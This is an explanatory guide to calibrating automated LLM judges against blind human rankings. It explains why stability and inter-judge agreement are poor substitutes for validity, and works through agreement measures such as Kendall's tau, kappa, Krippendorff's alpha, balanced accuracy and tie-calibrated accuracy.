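# Calibrating automated evaluators against human rankings before tuning them

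## What an automated evaluator is and why its tuning needs a human reference

An automated evaluator, or judge, is a program that scores, compares or ranks outputs in place of a person. The outputs may be summaries, chatbot answers or translations, and the program is now usually a large language model working from a written prompt. Developers use judges because human raters are slow and expensive. They also keep changing their judges, by rewording the prompt or moving to a newer model, and each change raises the question of whether the new judge is better than the old one. Calibration, in this setting, means checking a judge against items that people have already rated or ranked, and adjusting it to fit. (The word has another technical sense, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, which plays no part here.)

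For example, a team might publish a weekly digest of new research. A language model writes forty summaries of recent papers, an automated judge ranks them, and the team prints the top ten. For each summary, the judge receives the paper, the summary and instructions, often called a rubric, that describe what a good summary does. For some tasks, such as grading mathematics, developers also give the judge a correct answer for comparison.

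### Output formats and judge versions

A judge can give a single summary a score, such as 7 out of 10. It can also make a pairwise choice, naming the better of two summaries or declaring a tie, or it can rank the whole batch. A team can request the ranking directly or build it by sorting scores or counting pairwise wins. Yan, in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, recommends scores for fairly objective checks, such as whether a summary is faithful to its source, and pairwise choices for subjective ones, such as tone or coherence. Comparing every pair takes more judgments, since forty summaries make 780 pairs. However, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, expected scores to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes.

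A judge version is one fixed combination of model, prompt, scale and settings. Changing any of these makes a new version, and evidence about the old version does not automatically apply to it. *Dear Algo* (2026), which describes a search and recommendation system, applies this rule to a judge in production, treating validation as specific to the complete judge, including its rubric and pass threshold.

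Changing only the model behind an evaluator can greatly affect how well its ranking matches the human one. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, gave five models the same prompt and the same 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers, each with a human vote, and derived a ranking of nine chatbots from each model's verdicts. The correlation with the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89 on Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and -1 the reverse. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.89, while its larger Claude Opus 5.5 reached only 0.67. That gap is small in absolute terms, since it means that only four more of the 36 chatbot pairs were in a different order from the human ranking. Still, a team that upgrades its judge's model cannot assume that the new version will agree more closely with the team's readers.

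### MT-Bench and the human baseline

Checking automated judges against people became common practice through MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions that Zheng and colleagues released in 2023. Fifty-eight labellers, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six chatbots, and GPT-4 compared them too. The researchers then compared how often GPT-4 agreed with a person to how often two people agreed with each other.

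On first-turn questions, two people agreed 63% of the time with ties included and 81% when only clear choices counted. GPT-4, comparing answers in pairs, agreed with a person 66% and 85% of the time, respectively. Random choice would have given 33% and 50%. The human–human figure is the human baseline, which is how often one person agrees with the others on the same items, measured in the same way as the judge's agreement. Without that baseline, 66% would have looked like a poor result.

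The method spread quickly. By June 2023 a public leaderboard, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), listed GPT-4's grades on MT-Bench beside user votes. These figures are for old models, such as LLaMA-13B, and don't show how well a judge performs in late 2026. According to *Reliability without Validity* (2026), established judge benchmarks and their recent successors still use raw agreement as the main measure, although raters can agree by chance.

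### What two rankings leave open

Suppose a member of the digest team suspects that the judge rewards fluent summaries that overstate their papers' findings. She rewrites the prompt to penalise unsupported claims. The team runs the old version (A) and the new one (B) on the same forty summaries, and four of the top ten change. A and B order 117 of the 780 pairs of summaries differently.

The team now knows how far the two versions differ and on which summaries, but not which version is better. The 663 undisputed pairs cannot favour either version. Leaving ties aside, on each of the 117 disputed pairs one version has the order that careful readers would choose and the other has it backwards. If readers side with B on 70 of these pairs and with A on 47, B's agreement with readers over all 780 pairs is about three percentage points higher than A's. If the split goes the other way, B's agreement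 is about three points lower.

*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial language models, also compared a DeepSeek model with Claude Sonnet 5 as judge. The two gave the same verdict on 91.6% of 3,000 responses. One researcher labelled all 252 disputed cases without seeing either verdict, and agreed with DeepSeek on three in five. The same person also labelled 252 undisputed cases, which are needed to measure how closely each judge matches the labeller, since disputed cases alone can show only which judge is closer. With the two groups weighted by how often they occur, DeepSeek matched the human labels on 91.4% of verdicts and Claude on 90.0%.

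That margin is thin and rests on one person's labels. The labels also showed that DeepSeek tended to reject answers that the labeller accepted, while Claude tended to accept answers that the labeller rejected. The judges' agreement rate could not have shown this. The researchers chose DeepSeek partly because they preferred to err on the strict side.

### Substitutes for human labels

Labelling takes time, so teams often look for a sign of quality that they can compute without it. Stability over reruns is probably the most tempting. It is one measure of self-consistency, which is how consistently a judge gives the same verdict when the team runs it again or swaps the order of the answers. A judge that gave every summary a 7 would be perfectly stable, but its scores wouldn't separate good summaries from bad ones. A judge that always chose the first summary would also be stable on reruns, though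 its choice would change if the order were swapped. *Reliability without Validity* reports that high stability on reruns often masks severe position bias of this kind.

When Zheng and colleagues added worked examples to GPT-4's prompt, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped rose from 65.0% to 77.5%. They kept the old prompt as their default, partly because the longer one cost four times as much and partly because "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

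Choosing the more stable judge can even mean choosing the less accurate one. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open models score 300 responses three times each and compared the results with the average scores of nine people. LLaMA-3-8B repeated its score exactly on 97.3% of responses and Qwen2.5-7B on 92.3%. Yet LLaMA's scores missed the human average by 27.7 points on a 100-point scale, against 18.6 for Qwen. Both models are weak by current standards, so the size of these errors is a poor guide to how newer judges perform.

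Agreement between judges measures how similar the judges are. It would be good evidence of quality if the judges made independent mistakes, but they don't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different providers.

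*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026) compared models with human reviewers on 1,404 conference submissions. Single models agreed with human reviewers as well as other humans did, but the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the reviewers'. A panel of eight models scored papers only as well as about three people.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the digest team's problem. Han and Kim identified the rubric clauses on which five judges disagreed most and had a model rewrite them without using human labels. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that corrects for chance, but agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change (-0.007, 95% interval -0.037 to 0.021). A team that measured only agreement among its judges would have counted this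 result as progress. On the other two datasets, medical conversations and dialogue, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the criteria set in advance.

Spreading a judge's scores further apart on its scale doesn't change the order of the items, and it may exaggerate the differences between them. Wider spread still appeals to teams whose judge gives nearly everything a 7 or an 8. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge and a human rater ordered program listings similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.77, but the gap between raw and refined code was 2.8 times as large in the judge's scores as in the human's. By spread alone, the judge would have seemed better than the human at distinguishing raw from refined code. The study had only one rater and 20 pairs, which is too little data to establish whose gap was right.

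How convincing people find a judge's explanations shows how persuasive the judge is, not whether its verdicts are right. When a labeller's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the labeller GPT-4's reasoning. The labellers called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Some of those changes may have corrected real oversights, and the researchers took the result as a sign that the judge could help people. But it is hard to tell from such evidence whether a version of the judge gives correct verdicts or only persuasive explanations.

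### Reliability and validity

Using these substitutes conflates two properties that measurement theory calls reliability and validity. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that would recur if the measurement were repeated. Validity is how closely the scores track the quality that the team wants to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads four kilos too heavy is reliable, but repeated weighings on it will not reveal the error.

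*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) also distinguishes a judge's intrinsic consistency from its alignment with people, and notes that existing evidence often leaves unclear which of the two has failed. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, split validity into two testable requirements. A verdict should stay the same when an edit doesn't affect the relevant quality, and it should change when a small edit does. Judges that scored at least 0.90 on the first test scored 0.945 on it as a group, but only 0.319 on the second. Their verdicts were stable partly because they failed to respond to changes that mattered.

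To assess the judge's validity, the digest team needs a reference set from outside the judge. This is a set of items that people have rated or ranked without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the team uses it as the standard for every version of the judge. The standard is imperfect because people disagree among themselves and can also be swayed by appearances. Chen and colleagues found that simple predictors using only surface form reproduced 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. A judge could therefore match people fairly often for poor reasons. Even so, the team can use a reference set to decide in which direction to tune the judge, which it can't do with A's and B's rankings alone.

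### The order of work

1. Collect human rankings from people who have not seen the judge's verdicts.
2. Measure how far those people agree with each other.
3. Score the current judge version against their rankings.
4. Tune the prompt, model or scale on one part of the reference set.
5. Test the finished version once on the held-out set, the labelled items that played no part in tuning.

Blind collection guards against the effect that GPT-4's explanations had on the MT-Bench labellers. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, a guide for software teams, follows much the same sequence but does not keep the labelling blind. To save effort, it suggests that a model draft the labels and experts correct them. Experts who start from a model's draft may leave its mistakes in place, and a judge built on a similar model would then be scored as correct for making the same mistakes.

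Agreement among the people gives the team a benchmark for a good result and shows whether the task has a usable standard. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three automated judges agreed with each other on the comprehensiveness of legal analyses far more than three human annotators did, with an alpha of 0.41 against 0.09. Each judge correlated only weakly with the human consensus, but with human agreement so close to zero, part of that weakness must come from the consensus. Tuning a judge to such labels would mostly fit it to noise, so the sensible next step is to repair the rubric. Chrome for Developers advises teams to keep revising the rubric until their experts reach a chance-corrected agreement of 0.61.

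The team needs to score the current version of the judge before anyone edits it, because otherwise they cannot tell whether the edits improved it or it was already adequate. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) gives an example of the tuning itself. The researchers labelled 540 items for tuning and 108 held-out items without seeing the judge's initial scores or the names of the models. They repeatedly revised the prompt against the 540 items, then ran the final prompt on both samples with several judge models. Claude Opus 5 agreed best with the human labels on both samples, but it was too expensive to run at full scale, so they chose Kimi K3.

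A held-out set loses its value with use. If the digest team tests B on it, dislikes the result, edits the prompt and tests again, those items have become tuning data, and the next score will make the judge look better than it is.

No procedure for this work has become standard. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, found no accepted, rigorous way to decide whether a model can replace human annotators, and proposed a statistical test that needs only a modest set of labelled examples. Chrome for Developers and Anthropic both recommend checking evaluators against human labels more than once. Chrome for Developers also asks that the judge give identical verdicts on every rerun, and tells teams to realign it whenever its underlying model changes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends frequent calibration against experts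 for research outputs in particular, where specialists may disagree about whether a synthesis is comprehensive and the source material keeps changing.

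## How agreement with human rankings is calculated

A team with a reference set must still decide how to measure each judge version's agreement with it. Some measures compare the order of the items, while others compare the labels or the size of the scores. The choice of measure can change which version scores best, so the team should make it before seeing the results.

### Comparing orders

Suppose people rank five summaries A, B, C, D, E from best to worst, and the digest team runs each version of the judge on all five twice.

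| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | C E A D B | C E A D B |
| Version 2 | B A C D E | A C B E D |

Pairwise agreement is the share of item pairs on which the judge and people prefer the same item. Five texts make ten pairs. Version 1 matches people on four pairs (A over B, A over D, C over D and C over E) and reverses the other six, so its pairwise agreement is 0.4. Version 2 reverses only A and B on its first run, which gives 0.9. On its second run it reverses two pairs, B and C, and D and E, which gives 0.8. A random order would match people on half the pairs on average.

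Kendall's tau puts the same count on a scale from −1 to 1. If S is the number of pairs in the same order, R the number of reversed pairs and n the number of texts, then:

τ = (S − R) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Version 1 has a tau of (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2, and Version 2 has 0.8 and then 0.6. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) shows that without ties, tau is twice the pairwise agreement minus one, so the two measures rank judges identically. Pairwise agreement is easier to explain, since a tau of 0.8 can be mistaken for 80% of pairs right when it means 90%.

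Spearman's rho looks at how far each text has moved. If d is the difference between a text's place in the human ranking and its place in the judge's, then:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

In Version 1's ranking, A is two places out, B three, C two, D none and E three. The squares of these displacements add up to 26, so rho is 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. For Version 2 the squares add up to 2 and then 4, which gives a rho of 0.9 and then 0.8. Squaring makes large displacements count heavily. A judge that put the best text last and left the others in order (B C D E A) would have six of the ten pairs right and a tau of 0.2, but its rho would be 0.

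The same formulas measure self-consistency when applied to two runs of one version. Version 1 ranks the texts identically both times, so its tau between runs is 1.0, while Version 2 reverses three pairs, which gives 0.4. A team that chose by self-consistency would pick Version 1, whose order is slightly worse than random, even though Version 2 agrees better with the human ranking on either run and by all three measures. Five texts are enough to show the arithmetic but too few to choose a judge. Of the 120 possible orders, 14 have a tau of at least 0.6 with the human ranking, so a random order would do at least as well as Version 2's second run about 12% of the time.

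These measures weight a swap at the top of the ranking the same as a swap at the bottom. The digest team prints only its top ten, so it should also count how many of the people's top ten the judge selects. If the team printed two of the five texts here, Version 1 would select neither of the people's top two, while Version 2 would select both on its first run and one on its second.

### Comparing scores

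When a judge gives scores, the team can also use Pearson's r, which measures how closely the judge's scores (y) and the human scores (x) follow a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages. Spearman's rho is Pearson's r calculated on ranks instead of scores. A judge whose scores always rise with the human scores, but along a curve, has a rho of 1 and a lower r.

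A single extreme item can dominate Pearson's r. Suppose people score A to E at 74, 73, 72, 71 and 70, and Version 1 gives the same five scores in its own order, for an r of −0.3. The team then adds a blank page, which both the people and the judge score 0. Pearson's r jumps to 0.997, although the judge still ranks the five real summaries in the wrong order. Rho rises only to 0.26 and tau to 0.2.

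This problem has affected WMT, an annual machine-translation conference whose organisers test automatic translation metrics against human ratings. According to Thompson and colleagues, the organisers used Spearman until 2013 and Pearson from 2014. In 2021 they switched to pairwise accuracy, their name for pairwise agreement, partly because a few unusually good or bad translation systems had too much influence on Pearson's r. Thompson and colleagues also point out that pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the differences, a drawback that was one of the organisers' reasons for dropping Spearman.

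None of these correlations can detect a judge that is uniformly too generous. If people score five texts 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and the judge adds 20 points to each, then r, rho and tau are all exactly 1. Two simpler measures detect the problem:

mean absolute error = Σ|y − x| / n

signed bias = Σ(y − x) / n

The mean absolute error and the signed bias both equal 20 here. If the judge had scored half the texts 20 points too high and half 20 points too low, the mean absolute error would still be 20, but the signed bias would be 0. The team can correct a constant bias by subtracting it from the scores, but this does not correct scattered errors. A constant upward bias does no harm if the team only prints the top ten, but it matters if the team publishes everything above 65, since people would pass two of these texts and the judge would pass four.

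Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, divide the mean absolute error by the width of the scale, so that they can compare results across scales. On a 0–100 scale, the generous judge's normalised error is 0.2. They also use an intraclass correlation for absolute agreement, which falls when raters differ in level as well as when they differ in order:

ICC = (I − E) / (I + (k − 1)E + (k/n)(Q − E))

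I, Q and E are mean squares from an analysis of variance. I measures the variation between items, Q the variation between raters, and E the remaining variation. There are k raters and n items. For the generous judge, I is 500, Q is 1,000 and E is 0, so the coefficient is 500/900, or 0.56, whereas Pearson's r is 1.

Because each measure misses something, some researchers report several together. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar and translation, gives correlations alongside the mean absolute error, the signed difference and the share of ratings within one point of each other. *M-GATE* also warns against reading much into agreement within a narrow band of scores. Correlations usually fall when the items are similar in quality, because small errors are enough to change the order. For example, version 2's first run has a tau of 0.8 over five texts but −1 on A and B alone. A judge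 will therefore tend to look worse on a reference set of uniformly good summaries than on a mixed one, so the team should compare versions only on the same items.

### Comparing labels

Many judges give each item a label, such as pass or fail, and the obvious measure of agreement is the share of items that the judge and people label the same way. If people pass 90 of 100 items and the judge passes all 100, agreement is 90%, even though the judge missed every failure.

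Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of agreement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if people and the judge each assigned labels at random at their own overall rates. People pass 90% of items and the judge passes 100%, so pₑ is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. That equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. A different judge might fail ten items, five of them correctly. It would match people on 85 passes and five failures, so its raw agreement would also be 90%, even though it finds half the failures and the first judge finds none. Its pₑ would be 0.82 and its kappa 0.44.

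*Reliability without Validity* reports both figures for 21 judge models. On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, GPT-4o matched the reference label 66.7% of the time. A coin toss would match about half the time, and GPT-4o's kappa was only 0.31. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.6% with a kappa of 0.88.

The gap between raw agreement and kappa was much larger on MT-Bench, at 34 to 41 points for every judge. Chance agreement, which the researchers give as the cause, explains only part of it. Correcting 85% agreement for a one-in-three chance of matching gives a kappa of about 0.78, but the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a kappa of 0.51. The raw figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, while kappa was probably calculated with them included, which would account for much of the remaining gap. Agreement figures that cover different items are not directly comparable.

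Plain kappa treats all errors alike, which is a poor fit for ordered grades. Weighted kappa uses the distance between the two grades instead:

weighted κ = 1 − (average observed distance / average distance expected by chance)

The distance between two labels is the number of grades separating them (linear weights) or the square of that number (quadratic weights). For example, suppose people grade 90 summaries as poor, fair or good, 30 of each. Two judges also use each grade 30 times, and each gets 20 summaries wrong. One judge's errors are all off by one grade, while the other's are all poor summaries graded good or good summaries graded poor.

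| | Errors one grade out | Errors two grades out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain kappa | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Linear weights | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Quadratic weights | 0.83 | 0.33 |

Chen and colleagues add linear weights for ordered verdicts because an opposite verdict is a worse error than an adjacent one. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses quadratic weights for an ordered score and compares the judge's kappa with the kappas for all ten pairs of its five human annotators. The choice of weights can change a kappa considerably, so a kappa reported without its weighting is hard to interpret.

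Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters, and it still works when some raters have skipped some items:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. The analyst chooses how to measure disagreement. For unordered labels, it is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they differ. For numerical scores, it is the squared difference. For ordered grades, it depends on how many ratings in the pool fall between the two grades.

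In the 90-of-100 example, the pool holds 190 passes and ten failures. Two labels drawn at random from it differ 9.5% of the time, and the judge and the people differ on 10% of items, so alpha is about −0.05. Alpha and kappa are close but not identical for two raters and unordered labels, although *Reliability without Validity* describes them as identical. Kappa uses each rater's own pass rate, while alpha combines the two.

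When several people rate each item, the team must also decide what to compare the judge with. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) calculates ordinal alpha between the judge's score and the median human rating, and reports the same figure for a person held out of the panel. It also calculates alpha between the judge and each person separately and averages the results. The first method usually gives higher figures, because a median is less noisy than one person's rating. A team should therefore not compare a judge-against-median figure with a person-against-person one.

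### When one label dominates

Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all the items get the same label. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, gives an extreme case. On one quality, two sets of ratings matched exactly on 78.6% of items and never differed by more than a point, yet weighted kappa was −0.11. *AdversaBench* (2026) explains that when one label dominates, the agreement expected by chance rises towards the observed agreement, so kappa falls sharply even if the raters largely agree on the hard cases. Elsewhere in the legal study, where the values were well spread, kappa was 0.85 or higher.

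This effect makes fixed kappa thresholds unreliable. A judge that correctly recognises 80% of good items and 80% of bad ones has a kappa of 0.60 on a reference set that is half good and half bad, but only 0.35 on a set that is 90% good. Under a rule such as "kappa must exceed 0.6", the judge would narrowly fail on the first set and fail by a wide margin on the second.

One proposed remedy replaces expected agreement with a constant. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of legal simulation, uses prevalence-adjusted kappa, which sets pₑ to 1/k for k categories. With two labels, this reduces to 2pₒ − 1. The study treats 0.70 or more as strong agreement, so the judge that passes all 100 items would qualify with a score of 0.80. The adjustment avoids kappa's collapse by removing the correction that showed this judge was useless, so it is unsafe as the only measure.

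It is better to look at good and bad items separately. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend two equivalent measures for pass/fail judges:

Youden's J = share of failures caught − share of good items wrongly failed

balanced accuracy = (J + 1) / 2

The judge that passes everything has a J of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Neither measure depends on how common failures are. A judge's reported failure rate is (share caught × true rate) + (share wrongly failed × (1 − true rate)), so the reported gap between two systems' failure rates is the true gap multiplied by J. With a J of 0.6, a real difference of ten percentage points appears as six.

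Collot and colleagues give an example in which the measures rank two judges differently. Among 1,000 responses, 83 broke a policy. Judge A caught 63 of these and wrongly flagged 133 others. Judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. B has higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), but A has higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). Kappa, calculated from the same counts, is higher for B (0.42 against 0.38).

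In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing a judge by balanced accuracy identified the best one for ranking models 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy. The simulated judges ranged from useless to perfect, so the advantage may differ among the strong judges that teams consider. The recommendation also depends on the purpose, which here is to compare rates between systems. An editor who must reread every flagged summary may reasonably prefer Judge B.

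Collot and colleagues argue that chance correction is irrelevant when the true labels are known. That is fair for policy violations with settled answers, but less so for summary quality, where the human label is one opinion among several. Balanced accuracy is still useful for summaries if the reference set contains enough failures. With only ten failures, missing one more lowers the judge's catch rate by ten percentage points.

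### Ties

Ties arise easily. If the digest team averages each text's rank over Version 2's two runs, A comes first, then B, then C, and D and E tie for last. Nine of the ten pairs match the human order, and the other is tied.

Kendall's tau-b allows for ties:

τb = (S − R) / √((S + R + Tₕ)(S + R + Tⱼ))

Tₕ is the number of pairs tied only in the human ratings, and Tⱼ is the number tied only in the judge's. The averaged ranking has a tau-b of 9/√(9 × 10), or 0.95. The basic formula, also called tau-a, gives 0.90 because its denominator includes all ten pairs.

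*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) found that people's scores tied on 42% to 53% of pairs in three sets of translations, mostly because both translations were free of errors. A metric built on GPT-4 tied 47% to 70% of pairs, while metrics trained to output decimal scores tied at most 1.3%. Judges also differ in how much of a scale they use. According to *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, one model may use all five scores on a five-point scale while another effectively uses only three.

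Tau-b gives an evaluator no credit for tying two texts that people also tied. Deutsch and colleagues illustrate this with six texts that people score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2.

| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Tau-b | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Pairwise accuracy with ties | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The first judge gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. The second invents an order for six pairs that people found equal, yet tau-b barely separates the two. Deutsch and colleagues therefore count a shared tie as a correct answer:

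pairwise accuracy with ties = (S + Tₕⱼ) / all pairs

Tₕⱼ is the number of pairs tied in both sets of scores. This measure also prevents a way of inflating tau-b. If a judge gives every translation of one sentence the same score, tau-b becomes 0/0, and analysts usually drop that sentence from the average. A judge could therefore raise its average by giving identical scores to all translations of each hard sentence. The metric MaTESe had a higher tau-b than Metric-X, but its average covered only 773 sentences, against 1,133 for Metric-X. On the same 773, Metric-X was ahead by 0.296 to 0.281. Kappa is also undefined when both raters give a single label throughout, and Chen and colleagues report such cases as 0.

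Counting shared ties puts judges with decimal scores at a disadvantage, since they almost never give two texts exactly the same score. Deutsch and colleagues correct this with tie calibration:

1. List the differences between the judge's scores for every pair of texts.
2. Try each difference as a threshold, and treat any pair closer than the threshold as tied.
3. Keep the threshold that gives the highest pairwise accuracy with ties.

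If the second judge had given scores of 0, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.90, a threshold of 0.10 would tie the first four texts and raise the judge's accuracy from 0.60 to 1.

The choice of agreement measure changed the results considerably. Among 18 metrics for English–German translation, one based on GPT-4 ranked first by tau-b, fifteenth by an older WMT formula that counts a metric's ties as errors, and sixth by tie-calibrated accuracy.

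Even with tie calibration, the best real metric scored only 0.605 on the English–German data, while a dummy metric that called every pair a tie scored 0.534, so a team should always calculate this baseline. A threshold may also not carry over to new data. For Chinese–English translation, 23% of pairs were tied in one year and 41% in the next, and neither year's threshold worked well on the other year's data. Deutsch and colleagues set the threshold on the test data, which is reasonable for comparing finished metrics on equal terms. A team that will use the threshold in production should set it on the tuning items and treat it as part of the judge version.

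### Items and systems

So far we have looked at item-level agreement, where the items are individual texts. Many teams instead use a judge to decide which of several models writes better summaries. They average the judge's scores for each model and compare these averages with the human averages, which measures system-level agreement. The correlations that Han and Kim found when they swapped judge models were system-level.

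System-level correlations are usually higher. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), people and a panel of three judge models rated 300 responses from 25 models on five traits. The correlation between human and judge ratings of single responses ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness (caution and readiness to refuse). Averaging the same ratings by model raised the range to 0.38 to 0.78.

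Averaging helps because random errors partly cancel out. If item-level agreement came only from real differences between models, and all the errors were independent, averaging m responses per model would turn a correlation r into:

mr / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Contreras had about twelve responses per model, so by this formula 0.14 should have become 0.66 and 0.60 should have become 0.95. He found only 0.38 and 0.78. Some of the shortfall may be chance, since he had only 25 models. But some of the item-level agreement probably came from differences between prompts, which averaging by model removes, and some of the errors probably recurred across a model's responses. The judges' verbosity ratings are a likely example of recurring errors. Across models, they correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Averaging more responses would not stop these judges from overstating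 the verbosity of models that write long ones.

He chose the 300 responses to cover the full range of the judges' scores. This tends to raise correlations, so the figures are not a good guide to agreement on ordinary output.

The digest team needs to measure item-level agreement because the team selects individual summaries. A judge that could reliably tell which of two models writes better summaries might still be poor at choosing this week's top ten. Item-level figures also vary with how the texts are grouped. Deutsch and colleagues distinguish correlations over all texts at once from correlations computed within each source text or within each system and then averaged. For a judge that picks the best of several answers to one prompt, the correlation within prompts is the relevant measure.

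Exact ties between systems are rare because each system's score is an average over many texts, but near-ties are common. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) formally treats human and metric judgments as estimates of which system is truly better, each based on a limited sample. When two systems' human averages are almost equal, a judge that prefers the lower-scoring one is therefore not necessarily wrong.

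Thompson and colleagues' soft pairwise accuracy takes this uncertainty into account. For each pair of systems they shuffle at random which system produced which translation, and recalculate the difference in average score. They repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one. A value near 0 means strong evidence that the first system is better, a value near 1 means strong evidence for the second, and 0.5 means that the data cannot separate them. With one p-value from the human scores and one from the judge's, each pair of systems earns:

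1 − |human p-value − judge p-value|

The final score is the average over all pairs. If the human p-value is 0.45 and the judge's is 0.55, ordinary pairwise accuracy gives no credit, while the soft version gives 0.90. If the human p-value is 0.01 and the judge's is 0.45, the ordinary measure gives full credit even though the judge's preference was nearly a guess, while the soft version gives 0.56.

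On one set of 14 translation systems, ordinary pairwise accuracy gave 21 metrics only 11 different scores, and five metrics shared one score. The soft version gave each metric a different score. Across six data sets, it found an average of 31% more statistically significant differences between metrics. WMT adopted it in 2024. Nobody knows the true ranking of the metrics, so there is no proof that the soft version selects better ones. The arguments for it are its stability and finer distinctions. It also needs many scored texts per system, so the digest team could use it to compare summarising models but not to rank forty individual summaries.

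### Choosing a measure

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that researchers commonly match the measure to the form of the verdict: kappa or an intraclass correlation for categories and grades, Pearson or Spearman for continuous scores, and win rates for pairwise choices. Win rates are the weakest evidence of agreement among these. If people and an automated judge both prefer model A's answer in 60 of 100 comparisons, their win rates are identical, but they may have made the same choice in as few as 20. The choice of measure also depends on the purpose of the scores, since a team can use the same scores to rank texts, apply a pass mark or compare models.

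| Use of the judge | Main measure | Also check |
|---|---|---|
| Rank a batch of texts | Pairwise agreement or Kendall's tau; tie-calibrated accuracy if ties are common | Spearman's rho, for badly misplaced texts |
| Select the top ten | Share of the people's top ten that the judge selects | Pairwise agreement over the whole batch |
| Choose the better of two answers | Pairwise agreement, with ties counted | Cohen's kappa on the same pairs |
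| Pick the best of several answers to one prompt | Pairwise agreement within each prompt | How often the judge's first choice is also the people's |
| Publish scores or apply a fixed pass mark | Mean absolute error and signed bias | Spearman's rho |
| Give ordered grades, such as 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa, with the weights stated | Signed bias |
| Pass or fail single items | Cohen's kappa | Share of failures caught, and share of good items wrongly failed |
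| Compare failure rates between models | Balanced accuracy or Youden's J | Whether the judge's errors favour one model |
| Rank models by average score | Soft pairwise accuracy, or Kendall's tau on the averages | Item-level correlation |
| Match a panel whose members rated different items | Krippendorff's alpha | The same figure for one person against the rest |

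## What a judge's repeatability can show without human labels

In the five-text example, the judge version that gave identical rankings across runs agreed with people slightly less often than a random order would. Repeatability is still somewhat informative, because a judge whose scores are mostly noise can't agree closely with anyone. Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams, makes both points precise. Here, repeatability means a judge's reliability when the team reruns the same version on the same texts, which the team can estimate from the correlation between two runs.

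### The reliability ceiling

Classical test theory splits every score into a stable part and a random error. For an automated judge, the stable part is the average score that a text would receive over endless reruns. Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in historical Perspective*, credits Charles Spearman with showing in 1904 how to correct a correlation for random error. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the relationship as:

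observed correlation = correlation between stable parts × √(judge reliability × reference reliability)

The correlation between the stable parts can't exceed 1, so the judge's correlation with people can't exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the judge's reliability is 0.8 and the human reference set's is 0.5, the maximum correlation is 0.63, which corresponds to about 72% pairwise agreement for normally distributed scores. With the same reference set, a judge with a reliability of 0.2 could reach only 0.32. That is a good reason to reject it, or to average its reruns, before paying for labels. But raising the judge's reliability from 0.8 to 1 raises the maximum only from 0.63 to 0.71, because most of the remaining limit comes from the unreliability of the human ratings.

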